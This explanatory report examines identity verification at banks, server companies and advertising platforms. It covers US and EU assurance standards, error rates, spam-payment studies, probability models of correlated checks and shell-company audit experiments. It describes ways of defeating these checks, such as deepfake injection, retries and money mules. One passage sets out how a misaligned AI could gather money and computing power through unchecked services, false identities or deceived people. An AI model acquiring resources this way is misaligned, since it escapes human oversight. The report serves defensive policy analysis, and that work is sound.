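# Identity verification as a shared control on access to money, computing power and advertising

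## What an identity check establishes

Identity verification means establishing who a customer is, usually before that customer may open an account. Banks do it because the law requires it. Companies that rent out computers, sell advertising space, register web addresses or match freelancers with clients also do it, some because the law requires it and some by choice, and they vary widely in how thorough they are. Together, these accounts supply money, computing power, an audience and other people's labour, so anyone who wants to gather all of these for a harmful purpose will meet some version of the same check several times. Whether the check is a strong safeguard or a single weak spot depends first on what it can establish.

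A woman starting an online shop might want accounts with a bank, a company that rents out servers, and an advertising platform. Of the three, the bank has the least choice about what to ask her. Before opening an account, it must, with some exceptions, obtain her name, date of birth, residential or business street address, and an identification number, which for a US person means a taxpayer number, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The bank must then verify her identity "to the extent reasonable and practicable", using procedures that let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows her true identity, according to the FDIC (2024), the federal insurer of bank deposits.

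The other two firms work under looser and more varied rules. A server company often requires only an email address, a phone number and a payment card to open an account. An advertising platform may ask for little more at first, and may require an identity document or company papers only later or only for certain kinds of advertisement. For both firms, the card partly serves as an identity check, because a bank has usually already identified the holder. All three firms may tell the shopkeeper that they have "verified" her, but they mean quite different things by the word.

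### From a claim to an account

The most detailed description of how a check works is SP 800-63-4, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, last revised in July 2025 (NIST, 2025). It is meant for federal agencies, but private firms may use it. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the volume on sign-up, covers identity proofing, which means establishing, usually once, that an applicant is a particular real person. It divides proofing into collecting a claim of identity, validating the evidence for the claim, and matching the applicant to the evidence. Authentication at later logins and monitoring of the customer's activity come after proofing.

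The claim is a set of details that distinguishes one person from everyone else the firm might serve. The US standard requires a government identifier, such as a passport or Social Security number, and recommends a name, date of birth and address. These details do not show that the applicant is telling the truth, because anyone who has stolen the shopkeeper's details can enter them too. Temoshok and colleagues therefore rule that knowing a Social Security number is not evidence of identity.

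To validate the evidence, the firm has to check that the document is genuine and that its details are correct. A trained employee can inspect the document, or software can examine a photograph of it. If a passport or card contains a chip, a computer can check the issuer's digital signature on it. The firm then compares the details with the issuer's records, such as those of a state motor vehicle department, or with a regulated source that draws on such records. The standard also requires a search of death records, which catches some applications in the names of dead people.

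A photograph is weak evidence that a document is genuine. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), a draft test standard from the FIDO Alliance, an industry association, warns that some security features do not show in ordinary light on a phone camera. It also says that an image of a document with no physical security features gives no confidence that the document is genuine. If everything is in order, the firm knows that the document is real and that a person with those details exists. It does not yet know who is holding the phone, and a thief with a stolen passport can pass this step as easily as the passport's owner.

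Matching the person to the evidence closes part of that gap, and the methods differ in what they prove:

- A comparison of the applicant's face with the portrait on the document, by software or by a trained employee, shows that the two look alike.
- A code sent to an address on record shows that the applicant can get at that postbox or phone. Temoshok and colleagues note that relatives and close associates can intercept posted codes.
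- A tiny payment whose exact amount the applicant must report back, or a login to an existing account, shows control of that account.

Under the US standard, firms can no longer verify identity by asking about an applicant's past, such as a former address, although they may still use these questions to help detect fraud. After a successful match, the firm must send a notice to an address or phone number it has validated, explaining how to dispute the application. This lets a victim of impersonation object, but only after the account exists.

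Authentication is a separate check from identity verification. When the shopkeeper logs in next month, the bank tests whether the user controls the credentials tied to the account, such as a password, phone or security key. A correct login proves that control, but the bank infers that the user is the woman whose passport it examined. That inference holds only while she has not lost, lent or sold her credentials.

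Monitoring is the only part of the sequence that concerns conduct. A bank looks for payments that do not fit the customer or that resemble known fraud, and it must report suspicious activity as well as identify its customers. The Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, and the banking regulators tell banks that a customer identification programme is only one part of compliance and will not satisfy the reporting rules on its own. Know your customer (KYC), the wider duty that lawmakers first imposed on financial firms, covers identifying customers, judging their risk and watching their accounts. Monitoring needs a history to compare against, which a new account lacks, and a payment to a server company looks much the same whatever the server is running.

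### Identity, intent and the people behind a company

If the shopkeeper plans to take orders and never ship anything, she will still pass every step above, because she is who she says she is. A genuine identity does not reveal a person's intent, and better cameras or documents will not change that.

A verified identity provides accountability. Temoshok and colleagues give the example of a person who changes the rate at which a dam releases water, where someone should be able to establish afterwards who did it. A correct name lets the police find a fraudster and lets a firm refuse her when she comes back. These consequences most deter people who live within reach of a court and expect to need the same name again. If someone uses another person's name, or persuades another person to apply, the consequences fall on that other person. The US standard lists the second case as a social engineering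 threat. A legitimate applicant is deceived, for instance by a supposed employer, into handing over documents or completing the whole process, so the document is real and the face matches it.

Companies can make it harder to tell who is behind an account. If the shopkeeper registers a company and applies in its name, the bank no longer has to collect a date of birth, and it collects a business address instead of a home address. The bank can confirm from a public register that the company exists, but this reveals little about who controls it. When an agent opens an account for someone else, the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the US bank examiners' manual, directs the bank to identify the person the agent represents. This helps when the agent discloses that they are acting for someone else.

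European law treats companies more systematically. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1502* (2015), which sets the assurance levels for electronic identities in the EU, has separate requirements for companies and for the link between a company and the person acting for it. At the highest level, the company must show its name, legal form and a unique national identifier, with evidence that is valid according to an authoritative source such as an official register. Its representative must also have passed identity proofing at the highest level, and an authoritative source must record the link between the two. The representative may delegate the role but remains accountable for it. These requirements establish that the company exists and that a known person may act for it, but not who owns the company or gives that person instructions. A company with valid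 documents and a hired director can therefore reach the highest level without revealing who controls it. The check is about as useful as what the firm doing the check knows about the company's owners and controllers, which it has to find out separately.

### Assurance levels

An assurance level is a graded standard for how much evidence and checking supports a claimed identity. The US levels depend on a ranking of the evidence. "Fair" evidence includes a bank account, a phone account or a student card. A physical driving licence is "strong" because its issuer follows written procedures under public oversight and it bears a portrait. "Superior" evidence, such as a passport with a chip or a mobile driving licence, also carries the issuer's digital signature, and the holder must have attended an enrolment session with the issuer. A bank account counts as fair because the bank has had to identify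 its customer, so a firm that accepts the account as evidence is relying on the bank's check.

The table shows the main route to each level. The US routes are taken from Temoshok and colleagues, and the EU routes from the European Commission. IAL stands for identity assurance level.

| Level | Evidence | Link between evidence and applicant |
|---|---|---|
| US, IAL1 | One piece, fair or better | Returned code, small payment, login to an existing account, or face comparison; remote or on site |
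| US, IAL2 | One fair and one strong piece, or two strong, or one superior | Stricter versions of the same methods, for every piece if the check is remote |
| US, IAL3 | As for IAL2, plus a biometric sample that the firm keeps | Comparison with the applicant on the firm's premises or at its kiosk, with a trained agent attending |
| EU, low | Evidence that the issuer may assume to be genuine, for an identity known to an authoritative source | The issuer may assume that applicant and claimed person are the same |
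| EU, substantial | Evidence that the issuer has checked, or that an authoritative source ties to a real person | Verified possession, with precautions against lost, stolen or revoked documents |
| EU, high | Recognised photo or biometric evidence, valid according to an authoritative source | Comparison of a physical characteristic with an authoritative source |

IAL2 and IAL3 require the same documents, but at IAL3 the applicant must also appear in person, and the firm controls the room and the equipment. This affects the scale of fraud as well as the accuracy of the check, because an attacker who needs fifty accounts must appear fifty times. Temoshok and colleagues design IAL1 against attacks that a script can repeat thousands of times, IAL2 against targeted attacks as well, and IAL3 against more sophisticated forgery and deception.

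The two scales are not equivalent, because a European level also covers later logins. "Substantial" requires two different kinds of authentication factor, and "high" requires protection against attackers with "high attack potential". The US standard grades authentication on a separate scale, so a strongly proofed person can have a weakly protected account. The European rules for "high" do not require a visit in person. They also let an issuer rely on an earlier check by another organisation, or on an electronic identity that the applicant already has. Identity wallets (apps holding signed credentials for use with many services) extend this principle. The shopkeeper's three accounts may involve none of these levels. The US bank rule does not name one, and a server company that accepts a card and an email address has done no identity proofing of its own.

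### Errors and attacks

Every automated check makes two kinds of mistake. Its false accept rate is the share of false documents or impostors that it lets through, and its false reject rate is the share of genuine applicants that it turns away. If a system scores each case, the operator chooses the passing score, and a stricter setting lowers the false accept rate but raises the false reject rate.

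The US standard allows document-checking software to accept at most 10 percent of fraudulent documents and reject at most 10 percent of genuine ones. These limits follow a recommendation that the Department of Homeland Security based on its own tests, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Face comparison must meet stricter limits of at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons between different people and at most one failure to match in 100 comparisons of the same person.

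One in ten is a generous allowance for forged documents. A forger who made ten attempts, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success, would get at least one document through with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and the standard recommends that firms watch for bursts of applications and for devices that keep reappearing. Multiplying the ceilings together does not give the strength of the whole check, because its parts defend against different things. Face comparison is the main obstacle to someone with a stolen document, but it does much less against a forged one, which the document check and the issuer's records have to catch.

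False rejects matter for security as well as fairness. People who lack the usual documents, or whose faces the software fails to match, need another way to be verified. The US standard recommends "trusted referees", trained staff who may decide such cases on their merits. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that these exceptions carry some risk, and they require controls against collusion wherever staff can influence the outcome. A firm that rejects many honest applicants will have to make more of these exceptions and so take on more of that risk.

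Deliberate attacks on the camera check take two forms. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video on a screen. The usual defence is a liveness check, which tests whether the face belongs to a person who is present. The US standard requires that fewer than 7 percent of such impostor attempts succeed. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false images into the data stream between the camera and the system that makes the comparison. Either attack can use a deepfake, a synthetic image or video made with AI. Temoshok and colleagues consider every form of remote proofing vulnerable to injection to some degree, including live video calls with an employee. They require firms to test whether the images come from a genuine sensor and to check them for signs of manipulation. They judge that liveness checks make injection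 harder but do not cover every case.

All of this assumes a human applicant. The US standard covers only natural persons, defining one as a "real-life human being, not synthetic or artificial". A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, has no date of birth, taxpayer number or face, and could not truthfully complete even IAL1. To hold money, rent servers or buy advertising, it would need services that do not check identity, a false identity good enough to pass, or access to the accounts of people who have already passed, whether stolen, bought or obtained by deception. Temoshok and colleagues treat AI as a tool that attackers use to forge documents and faces or to work at greater scale, not as a separate type of threat. Their error ceilings and injection controls therefore address false identities, but do much less about a willing or deceived person who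 applies in her own name and then acts on the AI's behalf, since every answer she gives at sign-up is true.

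## Shared chokepoint or shared point of failure: the two arguments

Identity verification is a shared chokepoint if every firm where an attacker needs an account checks who she is, because better checks then make it harder for her to get money, computing power and an audience. But a false identity that satisfies one firm may also satisfy the others. Verification is then a shared point of failure, because an attacker who defeats it once can get past every control that depends on it. Both descriptions can fit the same system. Which fits better depends on how many of the accounts the attacker needs and what happens after one firm catches her.

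### The premises

The chokepoint argument rests on five premises.

1. Each route passes an identity check. For banks the law sees to this. Elsewhere it is partly a proposal: *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) discusses a US plan from early 2024 to make computing providers identify their foreign customers, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that AI developers could vet users of their riskier models roughly as banks vet customers.
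2. The check stops many false applicants.
3. Verified access stays with the verified person, who does not lose, lend or sell it.
4. No adequate unchecked channel exists. An unchecked channel that is slow, costly or small may not be adequate, so this premise can survive the existence of some alternatives.
5. Discovery at one firm leads to closure at others.

Stricter identity proofing only helps stop false applicants, so a government could spend heavily on it and leave the rest of the argument as weak as before.

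The opposing argument is that fooling one firm with a false identity makes it cheaper to fool the next. A convincing identity takes money and effort to create, but most of that expense comes once. Firms ask for much the same things (a passport, a face, a phone number) and rely on one another's checks, as a server company does when it accepts a bank's card. More uniform checks raise the reward for beating them, so an attacker can afford to spend more on one very good identity than on several mediocre ones.

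This argument depends on the identity working at more than one firm and surviving repeated use. The two arguments conflict over reuse, which saves the attacker money but also gives investigators more chances to notice her and more accounts to close once they do.

### Why a few banks mattered more than thousands of domains

Much of the evidence for chokepoints comes from research on junk email. A seller of counterfeit pills in 2010 needed a web address, a server, a supplier, a way to send messages and a bank willing to take card payments. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues asked in *Click Trajectories* (2011) which of these had the fewest substitutes.

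The researchers collected 969 million web addresses from spam between August and October 2010 and used software to visit sites on the domains behind 98 percent of them. Among the sites selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods and software, they identified 45 affiliate programmes. These businesses run the shopfront and take the payment, while independent advertisers bring in customers for a commission. The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised, and their card issuer's records showed which bank had acted for the seller each time.

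Only 13 banks appeared in those records. Levchenko and colleagues weighted the programmes by the volume of spam that advertised them and estimated that three banks handled payments for over 95 percent of the goods.

Web addresses were fairly concentrated too, since a single registrar had sold almost 40 percent of the domains. But a seller who lost a domain could buy another, sometimes for less than a dollar, from any of about 900 accredited registrars. Servers were even easier to replace, because sellers could choose from thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers. A merchant account, which lets a business accept cards, required dealings with a bank, a card network and a payment processor, and usually took days or weeks to arrange. Few banks would knowingly take this kind of customer. When the researchers kept ordering for another four months, many programmes changed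 banks, but only one of the banks was new to the study. The banks were a chokepoint because they were hard to replace, which a count of how many sellers shared each supplier would not have shown.

In 2011 this was still a prediction about what would happen if somebody closed the accounts. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, could test it because Visa had tightened its rules and brand owners had begun to complain in earnest. A brand owner would buy something from an offending site and report it to the card network, which traced the seller's bank and told it to act or face a fine. Krebs on Security (2012), a security news site, quoted a programme manager who described fines of $25,000 per domain and banks that gave up the business altogether. Another man in the trade had already told the news site that card processors were the place to apply pressure.

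McCoy and colleagues attempted 676 orders from 40 programmes over about two years. They completed 429, through 30 banks, and compared the results with records of roughly 170 complaints. They looked at what happened to the next order after a merchant account fell out of use:

| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
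| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Programmes that drew complaints differed from the others mostly in changing banks more often. They were about as likely to stop taking payments, although being forced to move was also a punishment. Banks commonly held back a tenth of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost the account could lose that money too, in many cases more than $1 million. A seller could replace a suspended domain in minutes for a few dollars. Brand owners chose their targets, so the comparison is not an experiment. Some refused orders may also show only that a seller had spotted an undercover buyer.

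The averages also combine two quite different campaigns, one against counterfeit software and one against pharmacies. One software manufacturer pursued every counterfeit-software programme and went after each new account as it appeared. In 6 of the 16 cases where a software account drew complaints, no further order succeeded, and by late 2011 programme operators were announcing closures. One forum member wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for such software. Two programmes kept their banks by dropping that manufacturer's products, so it had no grounds to complain. The campaign against pharmacies was less consistent and their business was more profitable, and most of them found another bank. Some began demanding scans of driving licences from customers to keep undercover buyers out. One advertiser reported that only about a tenth of his orders then went through,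 so a business that imposes identity checks can lose many of its own sales.

Similar pressure worked elsewhere for a time. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) followed 60 services that accepted PayPal payments to knock websites offline, and found that reporting their accounts to PayPal limited their ability to take payments. But a market grew up in response. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) described intermediaries that process card payments for counterfeit sellers who can no longer keep their own accounts. One intermediary can serve many sellers, which is the kind of reuse expected under the opposing argument.

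*Platforms in Everything*, a later study of hosting by Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, uses records that police seized in 2018 from a hosting company that knowingly served criminals. The company got its servers from 394 legitimate providers, and the researchers found few points in that supply where intervention would have hurt the company. Its payments had been vulnerable to disruption, but a shift to cryptocurrency made them less so. The finding that banks are hard to replace therefore partly reflects the period in which it was made. In 2012, McCoy and colleagues reported that software sellers had tried Bitcoin without success.

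None of these studies tested whether an identity check catches impostors. In 2010 most pharmacy transactions carried the correct category code, so the banks could generally see what kind of business they were serving. Merchant accounts were scarce because banks were liable for refunds and could be fined by Visa. The studies are good evidence that closing accounts can hurt when replacements are scarce, but much weaker evidence that stricter identity checks would do the same. For the findings to apply to a server or advertising account, the account must be slow to replace, and somebody must be able to penalise a firm that keeps it open.

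### Three gates at ten percent

Whether sharing an identity helps an attacker depends on whether she needs all of the accounts or only one. If a bank, a server company and an advertising platform each let through 10 percent of false applicants, and the three outcomes are independent, an attacker who applies once to each has a 0.1 percent chance of opening all three accounts (0.1³) and a 27.1 percent chance of opening at least one (1 − 0.9³).

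If a false identity instead passes either everywhere or nowhere, with a 10 percent chance of passing, both figures become 10 percent. Attackers still get an average of 0.3 accounts each, but an attacker who passes one gate now passes them all.

When the identity checks are correlated, an attacker who needs all three accounts to collect money, run a website and advertise it is a hundred times more likely to succeed, while a thief who needs only one account of any kind is almost two-thirds less likely to succeed.

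Even a weak correlation between the checks has a large effect on the first attacker. If one false identity in ten is either accepted everywhere or rejected everywhere, and the rest face independent checks, the chance of opening all three accounts rises from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, while the chance of opening at least one falls only slightly, from 27.1 to 25.4 percent. A defender can rely on the product of three small probabilities only if the checks are very nearly independent, and they rarely will be if they all examine the same passport.

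Firms can also create correlation by sharing decisions, and the effect depends heavily on whether they share acceptances or refusals. In the table below, the attacker applies to the three firms in turn under the same false identity.

| Which decisions the firms share | Opens all three accounts | Opens at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Refusals: one refusal blocks all later applications | 0.1% | 10% |
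| Acceptances: one acceptance opens the other two accounts | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| Both: the first firm's decision settles everything | 10% | 10% |

Fraud warnings share refusals, which gives the defender the lower figure in both columns, while reusable digital identities share acceptances, which gives the attacker the higher one. Two schemes that both share identity information can therefore have opposite effects.

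Sharing refusals can shut out more honest customers. If three firms each wrongly turn away 10 percent of genuine applicants, independently, then one genuine applicant in a thousand is refused by all three. If the other two firms adopt the first firm's refusals, that rises to one in ten.

### Retries and the price of an identity

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of passing a gate, ten independent attempts have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success, as with the forger in the previous section. With ten attempts at each of three independent gates, and the freedom to use a different identity at each gate, she has a 27.6 percent chance of opening all three accounts and a 95.8 percent chance of opening at least one. If each identity instead works at every gate or at none, ten identities give her a 65 percent chance of opening all three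 accounts and the same chance of opening at least one.

An attacker who needs access to everything therefore gains more from retries than from perfect correlation. Retries raise her chance of success from 0.1 to 27.6 percent, while correlation alone raises it to 10 percent. Retries also shrink the advantage of an identity that works everywhere from a hundredfold to a little over twofold. Limiting repeated attempts protects a firm whether or not its checks resemble those of other firms.

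Cost often limits retries. If each attempt uses up a false identity that costs *c*, and a share *p* of attempts succeed, a usable identity costs *c*/*p* on average. With a hypothetical cost of $50 and the same 10 percent pass rate, one usable identity costs $500, and three accounts behind separate checks cost $1,500. If the other two firms accept the first firm's decision, $500 buys all three. Halving the pass rate doubles the price in both cases. If discovery at one firm also closes the other accounts, the attacker gets less time with them for the same $500.

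Defences have raised the black-market price of accounts. Google (2015) reported that it had made Google accounts 30 to 40 percent more expensive there by studying how criminals registered them in bulk.

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026), written by two people who work on fraud at the ride-hailing company Grab, argues that ordinary sign-up accounts get cheaper as a fraud operation grows, because software does the work. Accounts that can receive money do not get cheaper, because each needs its own identity review or a newly recruited money mule, a person whose genuine account moves someone else's money. The paper argues that organised fraudsters therefore cannot operate at large scale and low cost while spreading payouts over many accounts, so they reuse a few payout accounts.

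That reuse leaves a pattern. One customer on a tampered phone may be a coincidence, but hundreds of them paying the same merchant probably are not. He and Loh tested the idea on a past case of promotion abuse at Grab. On its own, one warning sign was right only 16 percent of the time. When they looked for merchants where it clustered, it was right more than 91 percent of the time, and the method still caught over 99 percent of the known fraudsters. They expect it to work less well where fraudsters can turn cryptocurrency into cash under lax controls. Grab could also see both ends of each transaction, whereas a bank, a server company and an advertising platform each see one account and cannot spot the cluster alone.

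All of this evidence concerns people in business. A pill seller gives up when costs exceed revenue, and a 40 percent price rise matters a lot to someone who needs ten thousand accounts. An attacker who needs three accounts for a single purpose, whether a criminal group or a misaligned AI, may hardly notice the increase. Price matters less to such an attacker than how long the accounts stay open.

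### Where real systems depart from the example

In practice, some firms' identity checks are weaker than others. The 10 percent figure matches the ceiling that the US standard sets for document-checking software, but it is not a measured rate for any of the three firms. A server company that asks only for a card and an email address might let through nearly everyone who has a working card. If it lets everyone through and the other two firms stay at 10 percent, the chance of opening all three accounts rises tenfold, to 1 percent, and opening at least one becomes certain. Anyone who needs just one account will look for the weakest check, so an average across firms is a poor guide to their chance of success.

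The order of the checks also matters. A bank account comes with a card, the card helps to open a server account, and money can buy advertising or labour. Passing the server company's check helps much less with opening a bank account. A false identity that gets past the bank is therefore more useful to an attacker than one that passes only the server or advertising check. This is a reason to make the bank's check the strictest, but it also gives attackers a reason to concentrate on it.

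The pass rate also changes from one attempt to the next. It will fall if firms watch for bursts of applications and rise if an attacker learns from rejected ones, so the 65 percent figure could be too high or too low.

The most damaging assumption to get wrong is that the attacker needs a false identity. If she persuades or pays a real person to apply in his own name, he is a genuine applicant, so his chance of being accepted depends on the false reject rate. If each firm independently turns away 10 percent of genuine applicants, he has a 0.9³, or about 73 percent, chance of opening all three accounts at the first attempt. After that, the chokepoint depends only on what the firms can learn from his conduct after sign-up and whether the first to close his account tells the others.

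## Banks and payment firms

Finance comes closest to meeting the first premise of the chokepoint argument, that every route to an account includes an identity check. Almost every country requires banks to identify their customers, lets a supervisor inspect their checks, and can fine banks that do them badly. But these rules leave banks more discretion than people often assume, and they are weaker for many related firms.

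### Two applications under the US rule

If the shopkeeper applies for a bank account in her own name, the bank must collect her details before opening it but may verify them "within a reasonable time" afterwards, according to the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*. The rule doesn't specify a number of days. Each bank sets the terms on which she may use the account in the meantime and decides when to close it if verification fails. An impostor may therefore have a working account before the bank finishes checking.

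A bank can verify a customer's identity with a document, typically an unexpired passport or driving licence, or without one, for example by comparing the customer's details with a credit bureau's records or asking another bank for a reference. It must check whether the customer appears on government lists of suspected terrorists and keep the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. The rule requires no face comparison or liveness check and sets no maximum false accept rate.

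A bank may also rely on another institution's check of the same customer. The reliance must be reasonable, and the other institution must have a federal regulator and its own anti-money-laundering duties. A contract must require that institution to certify every year that it is carrying out those duties. This arrangement lets institutions share acceptances, but the contract at least makes clear who was supposed to do the check.

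If the shopkeeper applies in the name of a company, the bank can verify the company using articles of incorporation, a business licence or a partnership agreement. The identification rule requires the bank to look into the people who control the account only in cases the bank identifies through its own risk assessment, and only when it cannot verify the company by other means.

A separate rule covers a company's beneficial owners, defined as anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company, plus one person who runs it. As of February 2026, banks had to include these people in the information they keep on a corporate customer, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations. The bank verifies their identities, but it may generally take the company's word that they are the beneficial owners.

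### Who owns the company

Much of this follows standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments founded in 1989 to combat money laundering. More than 180 countries have committed to its standards. Governments turn the standards into national law, which banks and other firms apply. The FATF does not supervise banks, but it reviews each country and can blacklist those that fall short. One standard requires that authorities be able to obtain "adequate, accurate and timely information" about who owns and controls companies. The FATF also expects banks to take a "risk-based approach", which means examining riskier customers more closely.

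European law is stricter about owners. The EU's Fourth Anti-Money Laundering Directive of 2015, tightened in 2018, requires a bank to verify its customer's identity from a reliable and independent source, identify the beneficial owner and take reasonable steps to verify that person's identity. Member states keep registers of beneficial owners, but a bank may not rely on these alone. Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 is due to replace most of the national versions of these duties with one set of rules from July 2027.

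The United States, by contrast, has stopped requiring its own companies to report their owners. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report this information to FinCEN. Court challenges disrupted the start of reporting, and in March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted US companies, according to BDO's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Relieves U.S. Companies of Beneficial Ownership Reporting Obligations*. The exemption became permanent on 14 August 2026. The U.S. Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that FinCEN will also delete what US persons had already reported. Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the US must still report, and they may leave out owners who are US persons, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements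 for U.S. Companies*.

The change removes a duty on companies but leaves the separate duty on banks in place. As a result, a bank that doubts what a US company says about its owners has no federal register to check it against. The usefulness of a register would have depended on whether anyone checked the entries. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that Britain's public register accepted declarations without proof, including one from a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain has since begun to verify the identities of directors and owners, which should remove false identities but does not prove that the people named are in control.

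### The firms around the banks

A payment processor carries card payments from a shop's customers to the shop's bank. US rules exempt many processors from the duties of a money transmitter because they handle payments for goods and services through institutions that already have such duties. Processors still check their merchants, largely because banks and card networks require it by contract and can make processors bear the losses. Visa used the same kind of pressure, through the banks, against sellers of counterfeit goods.

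Money transmitters, which send money or hold balances for their users, must have their own anti-money-laundering programmes, although the bank identification rule does not apply to them. For an ordinary transfer, federal rules require them to record the sender's identity only if the amount is $3,000 or more. In the EU, firms that issue electronic money have broadly the same duties as banks, but member states may exempt some prepaid products that hold no more than €150. These limits keep small payments cheap and convenient, but they restrict an attacker who needs one large sum more than one who needs many small sums.

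Many financial apps have no banking licence. The app finds the customers and often runs the sign-up check, while a partner bank holds the money and remains legally responsible for the check. The bank usually cannot use the reliance clause, because most apps have no federal financial regulator, so it has to treat the app as a contractor and supervise its work. One bank may partner with dozens of apps. If it supervises them poorly, an applicant with a false identity who is rejected by one app can try another and still get an account at the same bank.

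A server company that treats a payment card as evidence of identity usually cannot tell how carefully the issuer checked the cardholder.

### What company-formation firms asked for

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to test whether firms that set up companies for clients follow identity-check laws in practice. Around 2011, they emailed 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries, sending 7,466 emails in all. They wrote as 21 invented consultants, each of whom wanted a shell company, which is a company with no real business of its own, and asked what identity documents the firm would need.

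The researchers assigned the emails at random. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he came from a country associated with terrorism and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions offered extra money for confidentiality or mentioned the rules and the penalties for breaking them. The table gives some results for the international sample, as shares of all emails sent. The remaining firms asked for a document but did not insist on a certified copy.

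| Version of the email | Emails | No identity document needed | Certified document needed | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Extra payment | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| Penalties mentioned | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |

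Across both samples, 22 percent of the firms that replied asked for no identity document, and 48 percent fell short of the international standard as the researchers defined it. Their definition was strict, so the 48 percent includes firms that asked for a passport copy but not a notary's stamp.

Firms asked fewer corruption-risk customers than low-risk customers for certified documents, which alarmed Findley and colleagues. The difference came mostly from firms that did not reply. Among those that did, 34 percent asked the low-risk customer for a certified document and 33 percent asked the corruption-risk customer. These firms treated the two customers much alike, which still falls short of a rule that calls for more scrutiny of the riskier one. When the customer offered extra money, fewer firms asked for certified documents, but firms were no more likely to offer a company without asking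 for any documents.

To check whether silence was a polite way of refusing suspicious customers, the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to firms that had never replied, asking little more than whether they were still in business. In the international sample, 91 percent ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. Risk probably explains some of it, though, because the terrorism version of the email raised the share left unanswered by 13 percentage points, and the versions differed only in content.

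The firm's location mattered more than the customer's profile. On average, a customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens before one offered a company without asking for identification, compared with 12 in developing countries and fewer than 8 in rich countries. In the separate US sample, over 40 percent of the firms that replied asked for no documents, and only 10 of 1,722 firms asked for notarised ones.

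The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new rules on company ownership. Findley, Gullo and colleagues reported that offers requiring no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of approaches, while requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two lists of firms differed, so identity checks may not have actually weakened, but there is no sign that they improved.

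These emails tested whether a firm would ask for identification. The researchers bought no companies and submitted no passports, so the results do not give a false accept rate. A firm that replied casually might have asked for more before filing the papers, and one that demanded a certified passport might have accepted a forged one.

### What the banks asked for

A shell company is much more useful with a bank account, so the same researchers next approached banks, this time using real companies. They incorporated the companies in places that included Australia, Britain, Delaware, the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, and used a trust in Pakistan to signal a risk of terrorist financing. They then sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks, asking each to open a corporate account. Some emails mentioned the rules or penalties, and some said the owner insisted on secrecy.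 The amount of business the company claimed also varied at random, from $500,000 to $30 million.

Banks replied to 22.7 percent of the emails, according to *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2021), an early version of the study. About three-quarters of the banks had ignored an innocuous enquiry before the experiment, so here too most of the failures to reply were probably not due to screening. The researchers telephoned a sample of the unresponsive banks to ask why they had not replied, but could not get through to most of them.

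Secrecy and the link to terrorism made banks more likely to refuse. Other differences in risk had little effect, and the sixtyfold difference in business had no detectable effect. When the researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict the results, the scholars expected banks to be far more sensitive to risk. When banks did react, they mostly turned the customer away rather than asking for more evidence. The published article, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), reaches much the same conclusion, that banks "only marginally differentiated" between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all.

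About a third of the banks' replies that asked for documents did not specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). The emails came from research assistants who represented the companies but did not own them, so these banks might have accepted an assistant's passport and left the owner unidentified.

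An email exchange is also a limited test of a bank. The employee who answers may be working from a template, and the compliance department may not see the case until a formal application arrives. Banks that will deal with foreign companies by email may also be unusual. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how banks treat enquiries than of how many bad applicants end up with accounts. In an earlier, much smaller study, *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* (2010), Sharman went further by trying to set up companies without proof of identity and then open bank accounts for them.

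### Duties, inspections and fines

Written law explains some of the difference between countries. Findley, Gullo and colleagues scored the strictness of each country's financial secrecy and money-laundering laws in 2010 and compared the scores with how company-formation firms had behaved. The laws accounted for about 17 percent of the variation. Firms in the United States, the most important outlier, behaved much worse than its laws would suggest.

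One likely reason is that many US formation firms needed no licence and nobody inspected their files. *Global Shell Games* found that firms in several countries that regulated the trade asked for identification almost every time. Many tax havens had tightened their rules under pressure from richer countries, which had not always tightened their own.

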